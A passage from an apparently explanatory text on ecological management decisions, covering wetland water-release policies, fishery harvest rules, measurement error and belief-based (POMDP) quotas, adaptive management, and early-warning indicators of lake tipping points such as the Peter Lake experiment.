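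Overflow also helps explain why this policy gave the farms more water than the rule that stopped releases only at the occupancy limit (504 units a year against 409). Over many years, any rain that does not reach the farms must overflow, so the calculated policy lost about 46 units a year and the simple rule about 141. After the simple rule let occupancy fall too far, it stopped all releases until the species recovered, and the wetland probably filled and overflowed in the meantime.

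### How the decision threshold moves

Martin and colleagues repeated the calculation after changing one threshold at a time. The averages below come from 30,000 simulated years for each case.

| Water needed for colonisation | Required occupancy | Average release | Average occupancy | Average water level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 30% | 504 | 46% | 1,440 |
| 800 | 30% | 540 | 43% | 1,290 |
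| 1,500 | 50% | 487 | 66% | 1,480 |

The second row lowers the ecological threshold, so releases can usually begin at a lower water level, and the farms gain 36 units a year. The third row raises the utility threshold instead, so releases usually cannot begin until the water reaches a higher level.

Under the stricter requirement, average occupancy rises by 20 percentage points, while the average release to the farms falls by only 17 units, or about 3 per cent. A fuller wetland loses only slightly more water each year, through overflow. People arguing over whether to require 30 or 50 per cent might agree more easily after seeing these figures, although the trade-off could be much harsher in a real wetland.

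All three rows assume that the manager measures the water and the species perfectly and knows how both behave. When Martin and colleagues made the species' response to water less predictable, the best releases were generally smaller. Even a correct model needs data on random events. *Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Dynamic Programming in Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chen, Isik and Milz, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the error from estimating these events from a sample shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes roughly four times as many observations.

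### Looking for bends in an ecosystem model

The modellers chose 1,500 units as the wetland's ecological threshold, but in a real ecosystem someone has to find it. *Identifying Thresholds for Ecosystem-Based Management* (Samhouri, Levin and Ainsworth, 2010) proposes doing this with a large ecosystem model. The analyst chooses a human pressure, such as fishing, and some properties of the ecosystem that people want to protect. The analyst then runs the model at many levels of that pressure and tests whether each property changes along a straight line or a curve. If the line bends, the analyst locates the bend and looks for something easy to measure in the field, such as the density of sablefish or jellyfish, that shows how close the ecosystem is to that point.

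They tried this on a model of the sea off northern British Columbia with 53 groups of organisms, simulating 50 years at each of 15 levels of fishing, from none to ten times the current rate. Species diversity, the average position of species in the food chain and the ecosystem's resilience all declined as fishing increased. The estimated bends were at 3.3, 3.4 and 4.1 times the current rate. The uncertainty range for resilience was wide, from 1.3 to 6.6 times the current rate.

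Samhouri and colleagues call these bends utility thresholds because reducing the pressure there brings the largest improvement in something people value. But the bend comes from the ecology in the model, and the calculation leaves out the cost of fishing less, so the bend is not yet a decision threshold. The paper notes that policymakers may want to act at a lower pressure to reduce risk. The method also often approximates a smooth curve with two straight lines, which will always meet somewhere, so it can produce a precise-looking bend where the curve has no sharp change. The results are most useful as an input to a calculation like the one for the wetland, which also accounts for the available actions and their costs.

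### Three rules for one fishery

Some fisheries models are simple enough to solve by hand. *Pretty Darn Good Control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard one. It uses the growth equation from the discounting example, in which a stock of *X* tonnes grows by *rX(1 − X/K)* a year. Here *r* is the growth rate when fish are scarce, and *K* is again the largest possible stock, not the *K* in the pest formula. Suppose *r* is 0.4, *K* is 1,000 tonnes, and the objective is the largest long-run catch with no discounting. The stock grows fastest at half of *K*, which is 500 tonnes. At that size it adds 100 tonnes a year, and the fleet can take that amount indefinitely. In general, this maximum sustainable catch is *rK/4*.

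The best rule in the discounting example, catching everything above a fixed stock, goes by the name of constant escapement. Without discounting, it leaves half of *K* in the water:

*catch = X − 500 if X is above 500, and 0 otherwise*

If those 500 tonnes grow to 600 by the next season, the fleet takes 100 again. The decision threshold is easy to see, but the rule is harsh on fishers because the fishery closes completely at 490 tonnes. Few fisheries other than salmon fisheries use it.

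Constant mortality means catching the same fraction *u* of the stock every year, so it has no threshold for stopping. The stock settles where its growth equals the catch, at *K(1 − u/r)* tonnes, which gives a yearly catch of *uK(1 − u/r)*. This is largest when

*u = r/2*

The best rate in the example is therefore 20 per cent, which leads to a stock of 500 tonnes and a catch of 100 tonnes. The formula assumes that the year's growth depends on the stock before fishing. If growth depends instead on the fish left after the catch, as in the escapement example, the same catch comes from a stock of 600 tonnes, and the best rate is one-sixth.

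A text box in the 2023 paper by Montealegre-Mora and colleagues misprints the best rate as *rK/4*, which is the catch in tonnes. Used as a rate, it would set the fleet's catch at 100 times the stock. The correct rate, *r/2*, appears later in the same box. A person would spot the error at once, but software that copied the formula would need a check that the rate lies between 0 and 1.

The precautionary ramp is a compromise between these rules. Fishing stops below a lower limit, rises in a straight line between the lower and upper limits, and stays at a constant rate above the upper one. In their work on walleye, Montealegre-Mora and colleagues used a default version based on Canadian government guidance. It places the limits at 40 and 80 per cent of the stock to which the best constant rate leads, and uses that rate as its maximum. For the example, the limits are 200 and 400 tonnes:

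*rate = 0 if X is below 200*

*rate = 0.2 × (X − 200)/200 if X is between 200 and 400*

*rate = 0.2 if X is above 400*

The three rules give very different catches from the same stock:

| Stock before fishing (tonnes) | Constant escapement (tonnes) | Constant mortality (tonnes) | Precautionary ramp (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 300 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 500 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 700 | 200 | 140 | 140 |

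The rules also perform differently when an estimate is wrong. Suppose the true value of *r* is 0.2, half of what the manager believes. A constant rate of 20 per cent now takes fish faster than they can replace themselves at any stock size, and the population declines towards zero. Under the ramp, the rate falls as the stock shrinks, and the stock settles at about 333 tonnes with a catch of 44 tonnes, compared with a maximum sustainable catch of 50. Constant escapement is also safe here because its threshold of *K/2* does not depend on *r*, though a wrong estimate of *K* would shift it.

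A manager can also allow for error by setting the constant rate below the calculated optimum. With *r* at 0.4, cutting the rate from 20 to 16 per cent leaves 600 tonnes of fish in the sea instead of 500. The yearly catch falls only from 100 tonnes to 96, because it changes slowly near its maximum. This margin would not be enough if *r* were really 0.2, since the stock would still fall to 200 tonnes.

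The ramp's protection reduces performance when the manager's estimates are right. In the walleye simulations, the default ramp produced about 4 per cent less fish than the best constant rate, a difference well within the variation between runs. It scored about 9 per cent lower when the objective was a steady catch. The simulations included random survey errors, but the modellers had chosen the constant rate using the same fish model on which they tested it, so the results reveal little about the ramp's advantage when the growth rate is wrong.

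The best rule can also change with the ecosystem. In the 2023 paper's simulations of a single species with random variation, constant escapement was optimal and constant mortality did considerably worse. When the model contained three interacting species and the fleet caught two of them, a rule found by RL did best, followed by constant mortality and then constant escapement.

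## Allowing for poor measurements and uncertain models

The fishery rules above assume the manager knows how many fish are in the sea and how fast they breed. Real managers have only estimates of both, and a modest error in an estimate can cause a much larger error in the quota.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

Martin and colleagues distinguish four kinds of uncertainty, and a real wetland would have them all. The first is environmental randomness, such as changes in rainfall and food supply from year to year that happen whatever the manager does. The second is partial observability, which arises because surveyors overlook the species in some patches, so the occupancy figure contains measurement error. The third is imperfect execution, since a sluice may let through more water than the manager ordered. The fourth is uncertainty about the model, since ecologists may disagree about whether the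 species needs 1,500 units of water to colonise a patch or only 800.

Better surveys reduce measurement error, and experience can show which model predicts best, but managers cannot remove randomness such as variation in rainfall, so their policy must allow for it. Martin and colleagues added random variation to the link between the water level and the species' disappearances, to represent unmeasured influences such as food, and recalculated the best water releases to farms. When the species had to occupy 30 per cent of its patches, the average release fell by 6 per cent, from 504 to 475 units a year, and average occupancy rose from 46 to 51 per cent. When it had to occupy 50 per cent, the average release fell by 13 per cent, from 487 to 422 units a year, but occupancy still fell from 66 to 64 per cent.

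Randomness does not always call for caution, though. *Resolving the measurement uncertainty paradox in ecological management* (Memarzadeh and Boettiger, 2018) discusses a 1979 proof by W. J. Reed that, under fairly general conditions, a manager should leave as many fish in the sea when their growth varies at random as when it never varies. The proof assumes that the manager counts the fish exactly before every season, so each quota corrects for the last bad year. It also assumes that the reward is just the catch, with no sudden drop to zero like the one at the wetland's occupancy limit.

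Managers often use a safety margin to allow for imperfect execution. Memarzadeh and Boettiger describe how managers of many American fisheries calculate an overfishing limit, lower it to allow for errors in the stock estimate, and may lower it again because the actual catch can differ from the reported one.

### One bad reading

Measurement error is harder to allow for, because the rule can magnify it. Under the precautionary ramp with limits at 200 and 400 tonnes and a top rate of 20 per cent, a true stock of 300 tonnes should give a rate of 10 per cent and a quota of 30 tonnes. If the survey estimate is 420 tonnes, the rule applies the top rate and gives a quota of 84 tonnes. The 40 per cent error nearly triples the quota because it raises both the rate and the tonnage to which the rate applies.

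In the example fishery (a growth rate of 0.4 and room for 1,000 tonnes), a stock of 300 tonnes grows by 84 tonnes in a year. The correct quota would have let the stock reach 354 tonnes, but the mistaken one keeps it at 300. An equal error in the other direction, a reading of 180 tonnes, would close the fishery for a year, and the fleet would lose 30 tonnes of catch. Many of those fish would still be there next season.

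If a survey overestimates the stock by 40 per cent every year, the stock stays at 300 tonnes instead of recovering to 500, and the fleet catches 84 tonnes a year instead of 100. The manager does not cut the quota because each survey shows 420 tonnes, just above the upper limit.

Constant escapement, which was safe when the manager had the growth rate wrong, performs worst when the stock is overestimated. If 700 tonnes of fish are measured as 980, a rule that aims to leave 500 tonnes sets a quota of 480 and leaves 220. A constant harvest rate of 20 per cent, applied to the same measurement, takes 196 tonnes and leaves 504.

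### How far off real estimates are

An error of 40 per cent in a stock estimate is not unusual. Memarzadeh and Boettiger cite an analysis in which the average error was about 36 per cent. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues gave their simulated walleye surveys random errors with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, so a reading 40 per cent too high would almost never occur. Their trained policies may do worse on a lake with less accurate surveys.

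Nobody can count all the fish, so scientists estimate a stock's size with a model that combines past catches, surveys and biology. In *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024) compared 756 old estimates for 230 stocks with the latest assessments' estimates for the same years, since the latest assessment can draw on the most data. From one assessment to the next, the estimate for a given year changed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

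Two-thirds of the stocks had looked healthier at the time than they do in hindsight. The average overestimate across all stocks was 11.5 per cent, which a cautious quota could allow for, but 17 per cent of the assessments were more than one and a half times the later figure. The overestimates were worst for depleted stocks. With 14 years of hindsight, estimates for collapsed stocks had halved, while those for healthy stocks had risen by 23 per cent. A ramp using these estimates would allow fishing to continue on stocks that need a closure and restrict catches where fish are plentiful.

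Many overfished stocks also seemed to be improving in the last two years of an assessment, but the improvement disappeared in the next assessment. Edgar and colleagues call these phantom recoveries. An agent that relied on both the level and the trend of such a stock would get both wrong.

The method may explain part of the contrast between depleted and healthy stocks. A stock whose latest estimate is too low by chance is more likely to count as depleted, and its older estimates will then look too high. Edgar and colleagues reclassified stocks by their condition five years earlier, repeated the analysis and found little change, which reduces this concern but does not remove it. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Bias in Fisheries Models Could Be Driving Overfishing* (2025) adds that scientists disagree on how common such bias is. In it, Edgar suggests, among other measures, a "red team" that looks for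 worst-case scenarios and works to prevent a collapse.

### The northern cod

Northern cod, found off Newfoundland and Labrador, once supported the largest cod fishery in the world. In the late 1970s, Canadian managers set the fishing rate a fifth below their usual reference level so that the spawning stock could rebuild to between 1.2 and 1.8 million tonnes. In 1983 they believed it had, and scientists advised fishing at the full reference rate in 1984. The decision threshold worked as intended, but the stock estimate that triggered it was probably far too high.

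Some scientists saw the problem before the collapse. A Canadian working group formed in 1986 compared old and new assessments of several stocks in the north-west Atlantic and found that the original estimates were more optimistic than later estimates for the same years. The government closed the northern cod fishery in 1992. By then, according to *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?*, the weight of spawning fish had fallen nearly a hundredfold.

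*Lessons for stock assessment from the northern cod collapse* (Walters and Maguire, 1996) describes two ways assessment errors can lead to overfishing. Optimistic assessments lead directly to quotas that are too high, and optimistic long-term forecasts encourage building more fishing capacity than the stock can support. An oversized fleet presumably makes later cuts harder to impose.

It is less clear why the estimates were too high. A common explanation is that scientists relied too much on commercial catch rates, which can stay high while the population shrinks because crews look for the densest shoals and keep improving their equipment. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* (Shelton, 2005) questioned this account and pointed out that some supposed lessons of the collapse had not been validated with the available data. Offshore surveys also recorded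 a further steep fall after the closure, so explanations other than overfishing remained under discussion. Whatever the cause, a program that applied the same rule to the same estimates would have raised the quota in 1984, as the managers did.

### Acting on a belief

A manager who distrusts a single reading can compare it with earlier ones. Memarzadeh and Boettiger give the example of a stock that surveys have put at 51, 54, 49 and 51 per cent of its maximum in successive years. A rule that leaves 50 in the water sets quotas of 1, 4, 0 and 1. If the next reading is 75, the rule raises the quota to 25, although the stock has probably not grown by nearly half in a year.

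A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which the agent never sees the true state, only observations whose probabilities depend on that state. The agent therefore keeps a belief state, which gives a probability to every state the system might be in. *Partial observability and management of ecological systems* (Williams and Brown, 2022) explains the idea with American ducks. Managers never know the true number of ducks. The annual survey gives them a range of possible populations, some more likely than others, and they choose hunting rules for that whole range.

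After each action *a* and new observation *o*, the agent updates its belief *b* in two steps:

*b′(x′) = f(o | x′) × Σ P(x′ | x, a) b(x) / C*

The agent uses the population model *P* to predict how likely each new state *x′* is, summing over every state *x* the system might have been in. It then multiplies that prediction by *f*, the probability of getting this observation if *x′* were the true state. Dividing by *C* makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

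The update is simple when the prediction and the survey error both follow a bell curve. Suppose earlier surveys and the population model lead the manager to expect a stock of 51, with a standard deviation of 5, and the survey has a standard deviation of 10. The new reading then gets a weight of

*5² / (5² + 10²) = 0.2*

A reading of 75 therefore raises the estimate from 51 to 55.8, only a fifth of the way to 75. A manager who wants to leave 50 would take about 6 instead of 25. If next year's reading is also around 75, the estimate rises again, so a real increase still leads to a larger quota, but later.

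Solving a POMDP means finding the best action for every belief, given that later observations will change the belief again. This is much harder than solving the wetland problem. Even with only two possible states, a belief can be any number between 0 and 1, so the computer cannot list them all in a table. For a long time, ecologists could solve only problems with a handful of states. Memarzadeh and Boettiger used SARSOP, an algorithm from robotics that saves computation by concentrating on the beliefs an agent is likely to reach if it acts well. It can handle hundreds of states and actions.

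When measurements are uncertain, the survey reading that triggers a decision depends on the stock size the manager expected. In Memarzadeh and Boettiger's solutions, a manager who expected a small stock needs a higher reading before opening the fishery, and then sets a smaller quota, than one who expected a large stock. Anyone checking such a system would need to know its stock estimate from before the survey as well as the survey result.

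### How belief-based quotas perform

Memarzadeh and Boettiger found that managers with poorer measurements of a fish stock should usually catch less. Several economic analyses that predate these algorithms, starting with one by Clark and Kirkwood in 1986, had concluded that such managers should often catch more. Clark and Kirkwood made the problem solvable by assuming that the manager learns the exact stock at the end of each season, so errors never build up. Memarzadeh and Boettiger dropped that assumption.

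The study tested three rules on a simulated stock that followed a simple growth model with random variation: constant escapement, a constant rate set at 80 per cent of the theoretical best, and the POMDP policy. It ran each rule 100 times at survey errors with standard deviations of 0, 10 and 15 per cent. With perfect surveys, constant escapement and the POMDP policy performed almost identically. With 15 per cent error, constant escapement earned less than the cautious constant rate and left fewer fish, and with large errors many of its simulated stocks died out. A few high readings in a row were enough to cause this, because the rule sets the catch equal to the entire estimated surplus. The POMDP policy kept the stock near its most productive size with almost no loss of economic value.

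Overestimating the survey error also did little harm. A POMDP policy designed for 15 per cent error did nearly as well as the best possible rule when the surveys were perfect. A designer who is unsure how noisy a sensor is should therefore probably choose a high estimate.

Hill's *Artificial Intelligence Helps Manage Global Fisheries* describes a 2019 study in which Memarzadeh, Britten, Worm and Boettiger applied the POMDP method to 109 real stocks. They estimated each population's growth and mortality from historical data, projected it forward under different ways of setting quotas, and counted how many stocks recovered by mid-century. On average, 55 per cent of stocks recovered under current practices and 85 per cent under the POMDP method. Greg Britten told Hill that most of the gain came from avoiding catastrophic collapses, and that the algorithm had roughly rediscovered the precautionary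 principle.

These recoveries were all simulated. In the 2018 simulations, every rule also used the true population model, and survey errors were as likely to be low as high, so the simulations did not test the kind of bias that Edgar and colleagues report. If every reading is 40 per cent too high and the system assumes balanced errors, its belief about the stock will drift towards the wrong figure unless the population model is strongly inconsistent with that figure. The designer can include a possible bias as another hidden quantity to estimate, but this requires some independent evidence about the stock, such as a survey by another method.

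The Argentine hake fishery shows how the rules differ on real data. As the estimated stock declined, both constant escapement and the POMDP policy would have closed the fishery quickly, while the cautious constant rate would have kept boats fishing at a reduced level. When the estimate rose slightly in 1995, constant escapement would have raised the catch at once and the POMDP policy more slowly. The fleet's actual catch was almost always higher than any of the three rules would have allowed, so a better rule would have helped the hake only if it had been enforced.

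### Learning which model is right

A belief can also cover rival models of how the ecosystem works. Each model gets a weight between 0 and 1 that represents the manager's confidence in it. After each year, Bayes' theorem updates the weights:

*new weight = old weight × probability the model gave to what happened / C*

*C* again makes the weights add up to 1. Suppose the wetland manager gives equal weight to the model in which the species needs 1,500 units of water to colonise and the model in which it needs 800. The water stands at 1,200 units, and the next survey finds the species in several new patches. If that result had a probability of 0.1 under the 1,500-unit model and 0.4 under the 800-unit model, the weights become 0.2 and 0.8. A second year with the same result would make them about 0.06 and 0.94. In the meantime, the manager can calculate releases from a weighted average of the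 two models' predictions.

Above 1,500 units, the two models make the same predictions, so a manager who keeps the wetland full will never learn which is right. This is the weakness of passive adaptive management, in which the manager takes whatever action looks best under the current weights and learns only what that action reveals. Active adaptive management counts future learning as part of an action's value. An active manager might lower the water to 1,200 units for a few years, at some risk to the species, because the result would improve later decisions.

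Another limitation of Bayes' theorem is that it only ranks the models on the list. If the observed result had probabilities of 0.001 and 0.004 instead of 0.1 and 0.4, the weights would still become 0.2 and 0.8, although both models had given that result a very low probability. A program that reports only the weights would therefore seem increasingly certain. It should also report how well its best model predicts, and ask for human help when even that model repeatedly predicts poorly.

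### What information is worth

The value of information is the improvement in the expected result from knowing something before choosing an action. If model *i* has weight *pᵢ* and action *a* would produce *Vᵢ(a)* under it, perfect knowledge of the right model is worth

*Σ pᵢ max Vᵢ(a) − max Σ pᵢ Vᵢ(a)*

where each maximum is over the available actions. On the left, the manager learns which model is right and then chooses. On the right, the manager has to choose first.

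In the example fishery, suppose the growth rate is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.2, and the manager must choose one constant fishing rate. A manager who knew the growth rate would fish at 20 per cent if it were 0.4, catching 100 tonnes a year, and at 10 per cent if it were 0.2, catching 50 tonnes, for an average of 75. Without knowing it, the manager's best single rate is about 13.3 per cent, which gives 89 tonnes at the higher growth rate and 44 at the lower, an average of about 67. Knowing the growth rate is therefore worth about 8 tonnes a year in the long run, and research that costs more than the value of that extra catch is a bad investment for this objective.

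Information is useful to a decision only if it could change the action. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues gave some of their simulated managers the average weight of the fish as well as the total stock. Average weight adds information because the same tonnage can consist of many small fish or a few large ones. It helped when anglers wanted trophy fish, but not when the objective was total catch or steady catch.

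Monitoring can be one of the actions in a POMDP. Williams and Brown list a study of a forest pest in which the manager chooses each year whether to monitor, treat, do both or do neither. Such a policy has one threshold for monitoring and another for treatment. A survey is usually most useful when the estimated probability of infestation is near the point at which the best action changes, and least useful when the forest is almost certainly clean or almost certainly infested.

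### When to experiment on a living system

An experiment has to teach more than ordinary management would. The example fishery shows how easily it can fail to. Starting from 500 tonnes, the manager could close the fishery, fish at the compromise rate, or deliberately fish hard to see whether the stock can stand it. After three years, without random variation, the stock would be:

| Fishing rate | Stock if the growth rate is 0.4 (tonnes) | Stock if the growth rate is 0.2 (tonnes) | Difference (tonnes) |
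|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 781 | 648 | 133 |
| 13.3% | 585 | 456 | 129 |
| 20% | 500 | 376 | 124 |

Fishing at the compromise rate would distinguish between the two possible growth rates almost as well as hard fishing or a closure would. If survey errors grow with the stock, hard fishing gives a slightly clearer answer, because the stock would then be 33 per cent larger under the faster growth rate than under the slower one, compared with 28 per cent larger at the compromise rate. But hard fishing would risk losing a quarter of the fish. A closure would protect them, but the fleet would forgo about 200 tonnes of catch over the three years and could recover only some of it later. The manager should therefore fish at the compromise rate and continue the surveys.

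The wetland is a better case for an experiment, because normal management might never produce the conditions in which the models disagree. But lowering the water is worthwhile only if about three years of surveys could detect new colonies, the answer would change later releases, and enough years are left to benefit from it. The manager can reduce the risk by lowering the water in one of several similar wetlands and leaving the others full, so that the species can recolonise from nearby if the experiment goes badly.

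This reasoning fails when the experiment might push the system past a tipping point. Boettiger, Mangel and Munch point out that before a collapse, managers do not know where the tipping points are or whether any exist, and they have no data from the conditions in which one might occur. They cannot put a reliable probability on the worst outcome, so the value-of-information calculation includes a potentially large loss that they cannot reliably estimate. An automated system should not be allowed to run such an experiment just because its own model shows a small expected gain. An RL agent needs particular care because it learns by trying unfamiliar actions.

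### Ducks, a dammed river and horseshoe crabs

Chapman and colleagues classify the learning in three of the best-known American programmes as passive. In each, managers or analysts planned to learn from the results of decisions they would have made anyway.

The duck programme comes closest to the textbook method. Its models differ on how hunting affects the ducks' yearly survival and on how much crowding reduces breeding. If hunters mostly shoot ducks that would have died over the winter anyway, a long season does little harm, but if every duck shot is an extra death, the season should be shorter. The managers survey the ducks and make a decision every year, and their models are fairly simple, so they can repeatedly compare predictions with results. The weights on the models have shifted substantially since 1995. But the population models leave out climate change, which is altering the system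 they describe. Even with a longer record, evidence from the 1990s may now favour a model that no longer fits.

On the Tallapoosa River, the analysts monitored far more than their simplified model could use, including several species, temperature and recreation. The effects of a new flow pattern on fish also took time to appear, and the measurements were noisy. Chapman and colleagues ask whether a more detailed model would have captured more of the trade-offs. It might have, but data on fish cannot settle how much the anglers' interests should count against the power company's, which is part of the dispute.

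The Delaware Bay programme began after horseshoe crab catches rose in the 1990s and shorebird numbers fell steeply. Its planners included two interacting species and more possible harvests than a single-species model would need, and the proposed framework had only two competing models of the red knot population. Chapman and colleagues see this as a general trade-off, since making one part of the calculation more realistic leaves less computing power for another. Because the Commission has kept the female quota at zero, the programme also gets no direct evidence of how red knots respond to a female harvest, although crab numbers still vary for other reasons. Rejecting the harvest because the model is unproven makes the model harder to test, but it may still be the right choice for a threatened bird.

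Chapman and colleagues argue that such departures from the theory frequently reflect a failure of the models, although critics of adaptive management often blame a lack of discipline. The standard methods assume that someone can list the possible models, assign each a probability and trust that the system's rules will stay the same. Where those assumptions fail, managers fall back on experience and rules of thumb, which can account for local politics and details that no model includes. Relying on experience has problems too, because staff leave, goals drift, political pressure distorts decisions, and automated sensors now produce more data than a person can weigh. Chapman and colleagues suggest that RL could help by training an agent across many simulated versions of an ecosystem, so that its policy does not depend on picking the right one. They acknowledge that systems whose rules keep changing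 are still hard for RL.

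## Detecting an approaching tipping point

A manager may be able to tell that an ecosystem is approaching a tipping point without knowing where that point is. Near some tipping points, an ecosystem recovers more slowly from small shocks, which leaves a pattern in the measurements. Early-warning indicators are statistics that detect this pattern. They don't require a model of the particular ecosystem, so they are attractive when managers don't trust the available models.

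### Why recovery slows

Take the shallow lake again, with its phosphorus level *P*, loss rate *b* and recycling from the mud. Suppose a storm washes in a little extra phosphorus. The lake loses part of the excess, but the mud also responds by releasing more. For a small shock, the excess shrinks at the rate

*λ = b − 2P/(1 + P²)²*

The second term is the additional recycling that each extra unit of phosphorus causes. As the inflow from farmland rises, the clear lake settles at a higher *P*, where recycling responds more strongly, so *λ* falls. The lake then recovers from small shocks more slowly, which ecologists call critical slowing down. At the tipping point, *λ* reaches zero and a small shock no longer fades.

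Real lakes receive shocks all the time. If the lake recovers slowly, much of one shock is still present when the next arrives, so successive measurements resemble each other more closely. The correlation between each measurement and the next is the autocorrelation. The leftover shocks also add up, so the measurements spread more widely around their average, which raises the variance. Suppose a share *φ* of any deviation remains at the next measurement, and a new random shock with variance *s²* arrives each time. Then

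*autocorrelation = φ*

*variance = s² / (1 − φ²)*

With one measurement per unit of time, *φ* equals *e* to the power −*λ*. For the lake with *b* at 0.52, which tips at an inflow of about 0.074, this gives:

| Inflow | Time for half a shock to fade | Autocorrelation | Variance (relative to first row) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 1.6 | 0.65 | 1.0 |
| 0.050 | 2.5 | 0.76 | 1.4 |
| 0.070 | 7.2 | 0.91 | 3.3 |
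| 0.073 | 19.7 | 0.97 | 8.6 |

Most of the increase in variance comes very late. At an inflow of 0.05, about two-thirds of the way to the tipping point, the variance has risen by only 40 per cent, which a manager could easily mistake for the effect of a run of bad weather.

### Computing the indicators

The analyst first removes any trend or regular cycle, because a steady rise or a daily rhythm would also make neighbouring measurements similar. The analyst then computes both statistics over a window of recent measurements, moves the window forward by one measurement and repeats.

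Suppose six measurements from a lake deviate from the trend by 1, −1, 0, 1, −1 and 0. The variance is the average squared deviation, 4/6 or about 0.7. To get the autocorrelation, the analyst multiplies each deviation by the next, adds the products and divides by the sum of the squares, which gives −2/4, or −0.5. In a later window, the deviations are 1, 2, 2, 0, −2 and −3. The variance is now 22/6, or about 3.7, so the lake is swinging further from its trend. The autocorrelation is 12/22, or about 0.55, so the lake is also taking longer to return.

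Kendall's τ is a common test for a rising indicator. It is the share of all pairs of values in the series that rise over time minus the share that fall. If the autocorrelation in five successive windows is 0.60, 0.64, 0.62, 0.71 and 0.80, nine of the ten pairs rise and one falls, so τ is 0.8.

A longer window gives a more accurate estimate of variance but responds later to change. Even with 20 independent measurements, the estimate is typically off by about a third, and the error is larger when measurements are autocorrelated. Automatic sensors help by collecting more data in the same time. Batt, Eason and Garmestani (2019), in *Time scale of resilience loss*, found that autocorrelation behaved similarly whether they analysed frequent measurements or combined them into longer intervals. A monitoring agency may therefore not need to find one exact sampling interval for the warning to work.

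### The Peter Lake experiment

Peter Lake and Paul Lake in northern Michigan were two basins of a single hourglass-shaped lake until researchers separated them with an earth dam. In one study, sensors in Peter Lake detected signs of major change, in some cases more than a year ahead, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Early Warning Indicators Predict Ecological "Cliff"* (2013). In 2015, a team led by Michael Pace tested whether people could act on such signs in time.

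The team began fertilising the 2.7-hectare Peter Lake on 1 June, adding about 80 grams of phosphorus a day, along with nitrogen. Sensors measured chlorophyll, a sign of algae, every five minutes. Paul Lake received no fertiliser, so it showed the effect of the weather alone. The team also fertilised a third lake and planned to continue there whatever the indicators showed.

On 29 June, the indicators in Peter Lake passed preset limits, and the researchers stopped adding nutrients. The University of Virginia reports that algal growth soon declined and the lake came to resemble the unfertilised one. A large bloom formed in the third lake. The warning came more than two weeks before the bloom.

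This is unusually good evidence because the researchers fixed the rule beforehand and followed it on a whole lake, but it comes from only one lake in one summer. *Measuring Resilience and Stability with Dissolved Oxygen and pH Data* describes whole-lake fertilisation in five different years, which produced large blooms in some cases and none in others. The bloom in the third lake therefore makes it likely, but not certain, that Peter Lake would have had one too.

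Unlike most managers, the researchers also had a neighbouring lake to compare against and complete control over the nutrient supply. A lake surrounded by farms would keep receiving phosphorus for a long time after an alarm. Pace says in *Scientists develop method to warn of toxic algae blooms before they develop* (2016) that the method works if people can cut nutrients or treat the algae quickly, but that reducing nutrients from the start would be better.

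Similar signs can appear across space. *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation* (Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) reports that variance and correlation between places in a fertilised lake changed before a bloom, while those in an unfertilised lake did not. Measurements from many places might allow a warning where there is no long record.

### Whether a warning leaves time to act

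Reinette Biggs, Stephen Carpenter and William Brock used a 2009 simulation of a lake fishery to study how much time remains to act after a warning. Large predatory fish eat smaller fish, which eat the predators' young. Either group can stay dominant. The lake can tip towards the smaller fish because of too much angling or because of shoreline development, which removes the fallen trees where young predators hide.

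The time available to intervene depended on which of the two causes was driving the shift. Environmental Research Web's *Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (2009) reports that reducing angling could still prevent a permanent change ten years after the shift began. Shoreline restoration had to begin at least 45 years before the shift, because habitat returns gradually.

In the shallow lake, a fast response can succeed even after the inflow passes the tipping point. Phosphorus then starts to climb from about 0.31. If the manager can cut the inflow to 0.05 immediately, the lake will return to its clear state as long as phosphorus is still below about 0.58. If the inflow falls only gradually, phosphorus may pass that level before the cut is large enough.

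The indicators did not increase much until the simulated fishery had begun to shift. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Turning back from the brink* (2010) concludes that managers can use the indicators to prevent a shift only if they can change its cause quickly and do so as soon as the warning appears. If they can change the cause only slowly, the warning usually comes too late. Biggs and colleagues therefore recommended researching the critical levels at which managers should act, rather than testing whether an indicator is rising. The Peter Lake experiment used preset limits of this kind, but its researchers could also stop adding fertiliser within a day.

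### False alarms and missed collapses

Much of the early evidence for these indicators came from systems chosen because they had collapsed. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) argues that this selection can make an indicator look more reliable than it is. The prosecutor's fallacy confuses the chance of seeing the evidence if someone is innocent with the chance that they are innocent given the evidence. Similarly, a warning that appears before most collapses may also appear often when no collapse follows.

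Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. Conditions never deteriorated, so no tipping point was approaching, but 266 of the simulated populations collapsed by chance. The researchers computed variance and autocorrelation before each collapse and found rising trends more often than in a random sample of the same simulations. A population can fall below the critical size by chance only through a rapid run of bad luck, which raises both statistics.

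These populations did collapse, but the alarm was still misleading, because shortly before the end each was more likely to recover than to collapse, and a manager who responded would have found no worsening condition to reverse. A test that fitted a model of a system approaching a tipping point raised no alarm in any of the 266 cases, although Boettiger and Hastings do not claim that it is immune to the bias. They recommend repeated experiments, which avoid the bias.

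When collapses are rare, even a fairly accurate alarm is usually wrong. Suppose that 5 lakes in 100 are approaching a tipping point, and the alarm goes off for 80 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the others. It will go off for 4 lakes in danger and 19 that are safe, so only about 17 per cent of alarms are correct. Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If a program checks a safe lake every day for 120 days, and each check has an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 70 per cent. Overlapping data windows lower that chance, but a designer should still set the error rate for the whole season rather than for each check.

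Some collapses give no useful warning. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions (2013)* shows that when chance alone pushes a system out of a stable state, the shift and any signal before it must be fast. A rapid change in conditions can also carry an ecosystem past its tipping point before slower recovery becomes visible in the data. Gsell (2016) reports that stabilising feedbacks often keep the measured variables from changing systematically before a shift. Recovery can also slow before a gradual, easily reversible change, so an alarm based only on slower recovery would also go off when there is no emergency.

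### Classifiers that learn the warning signs
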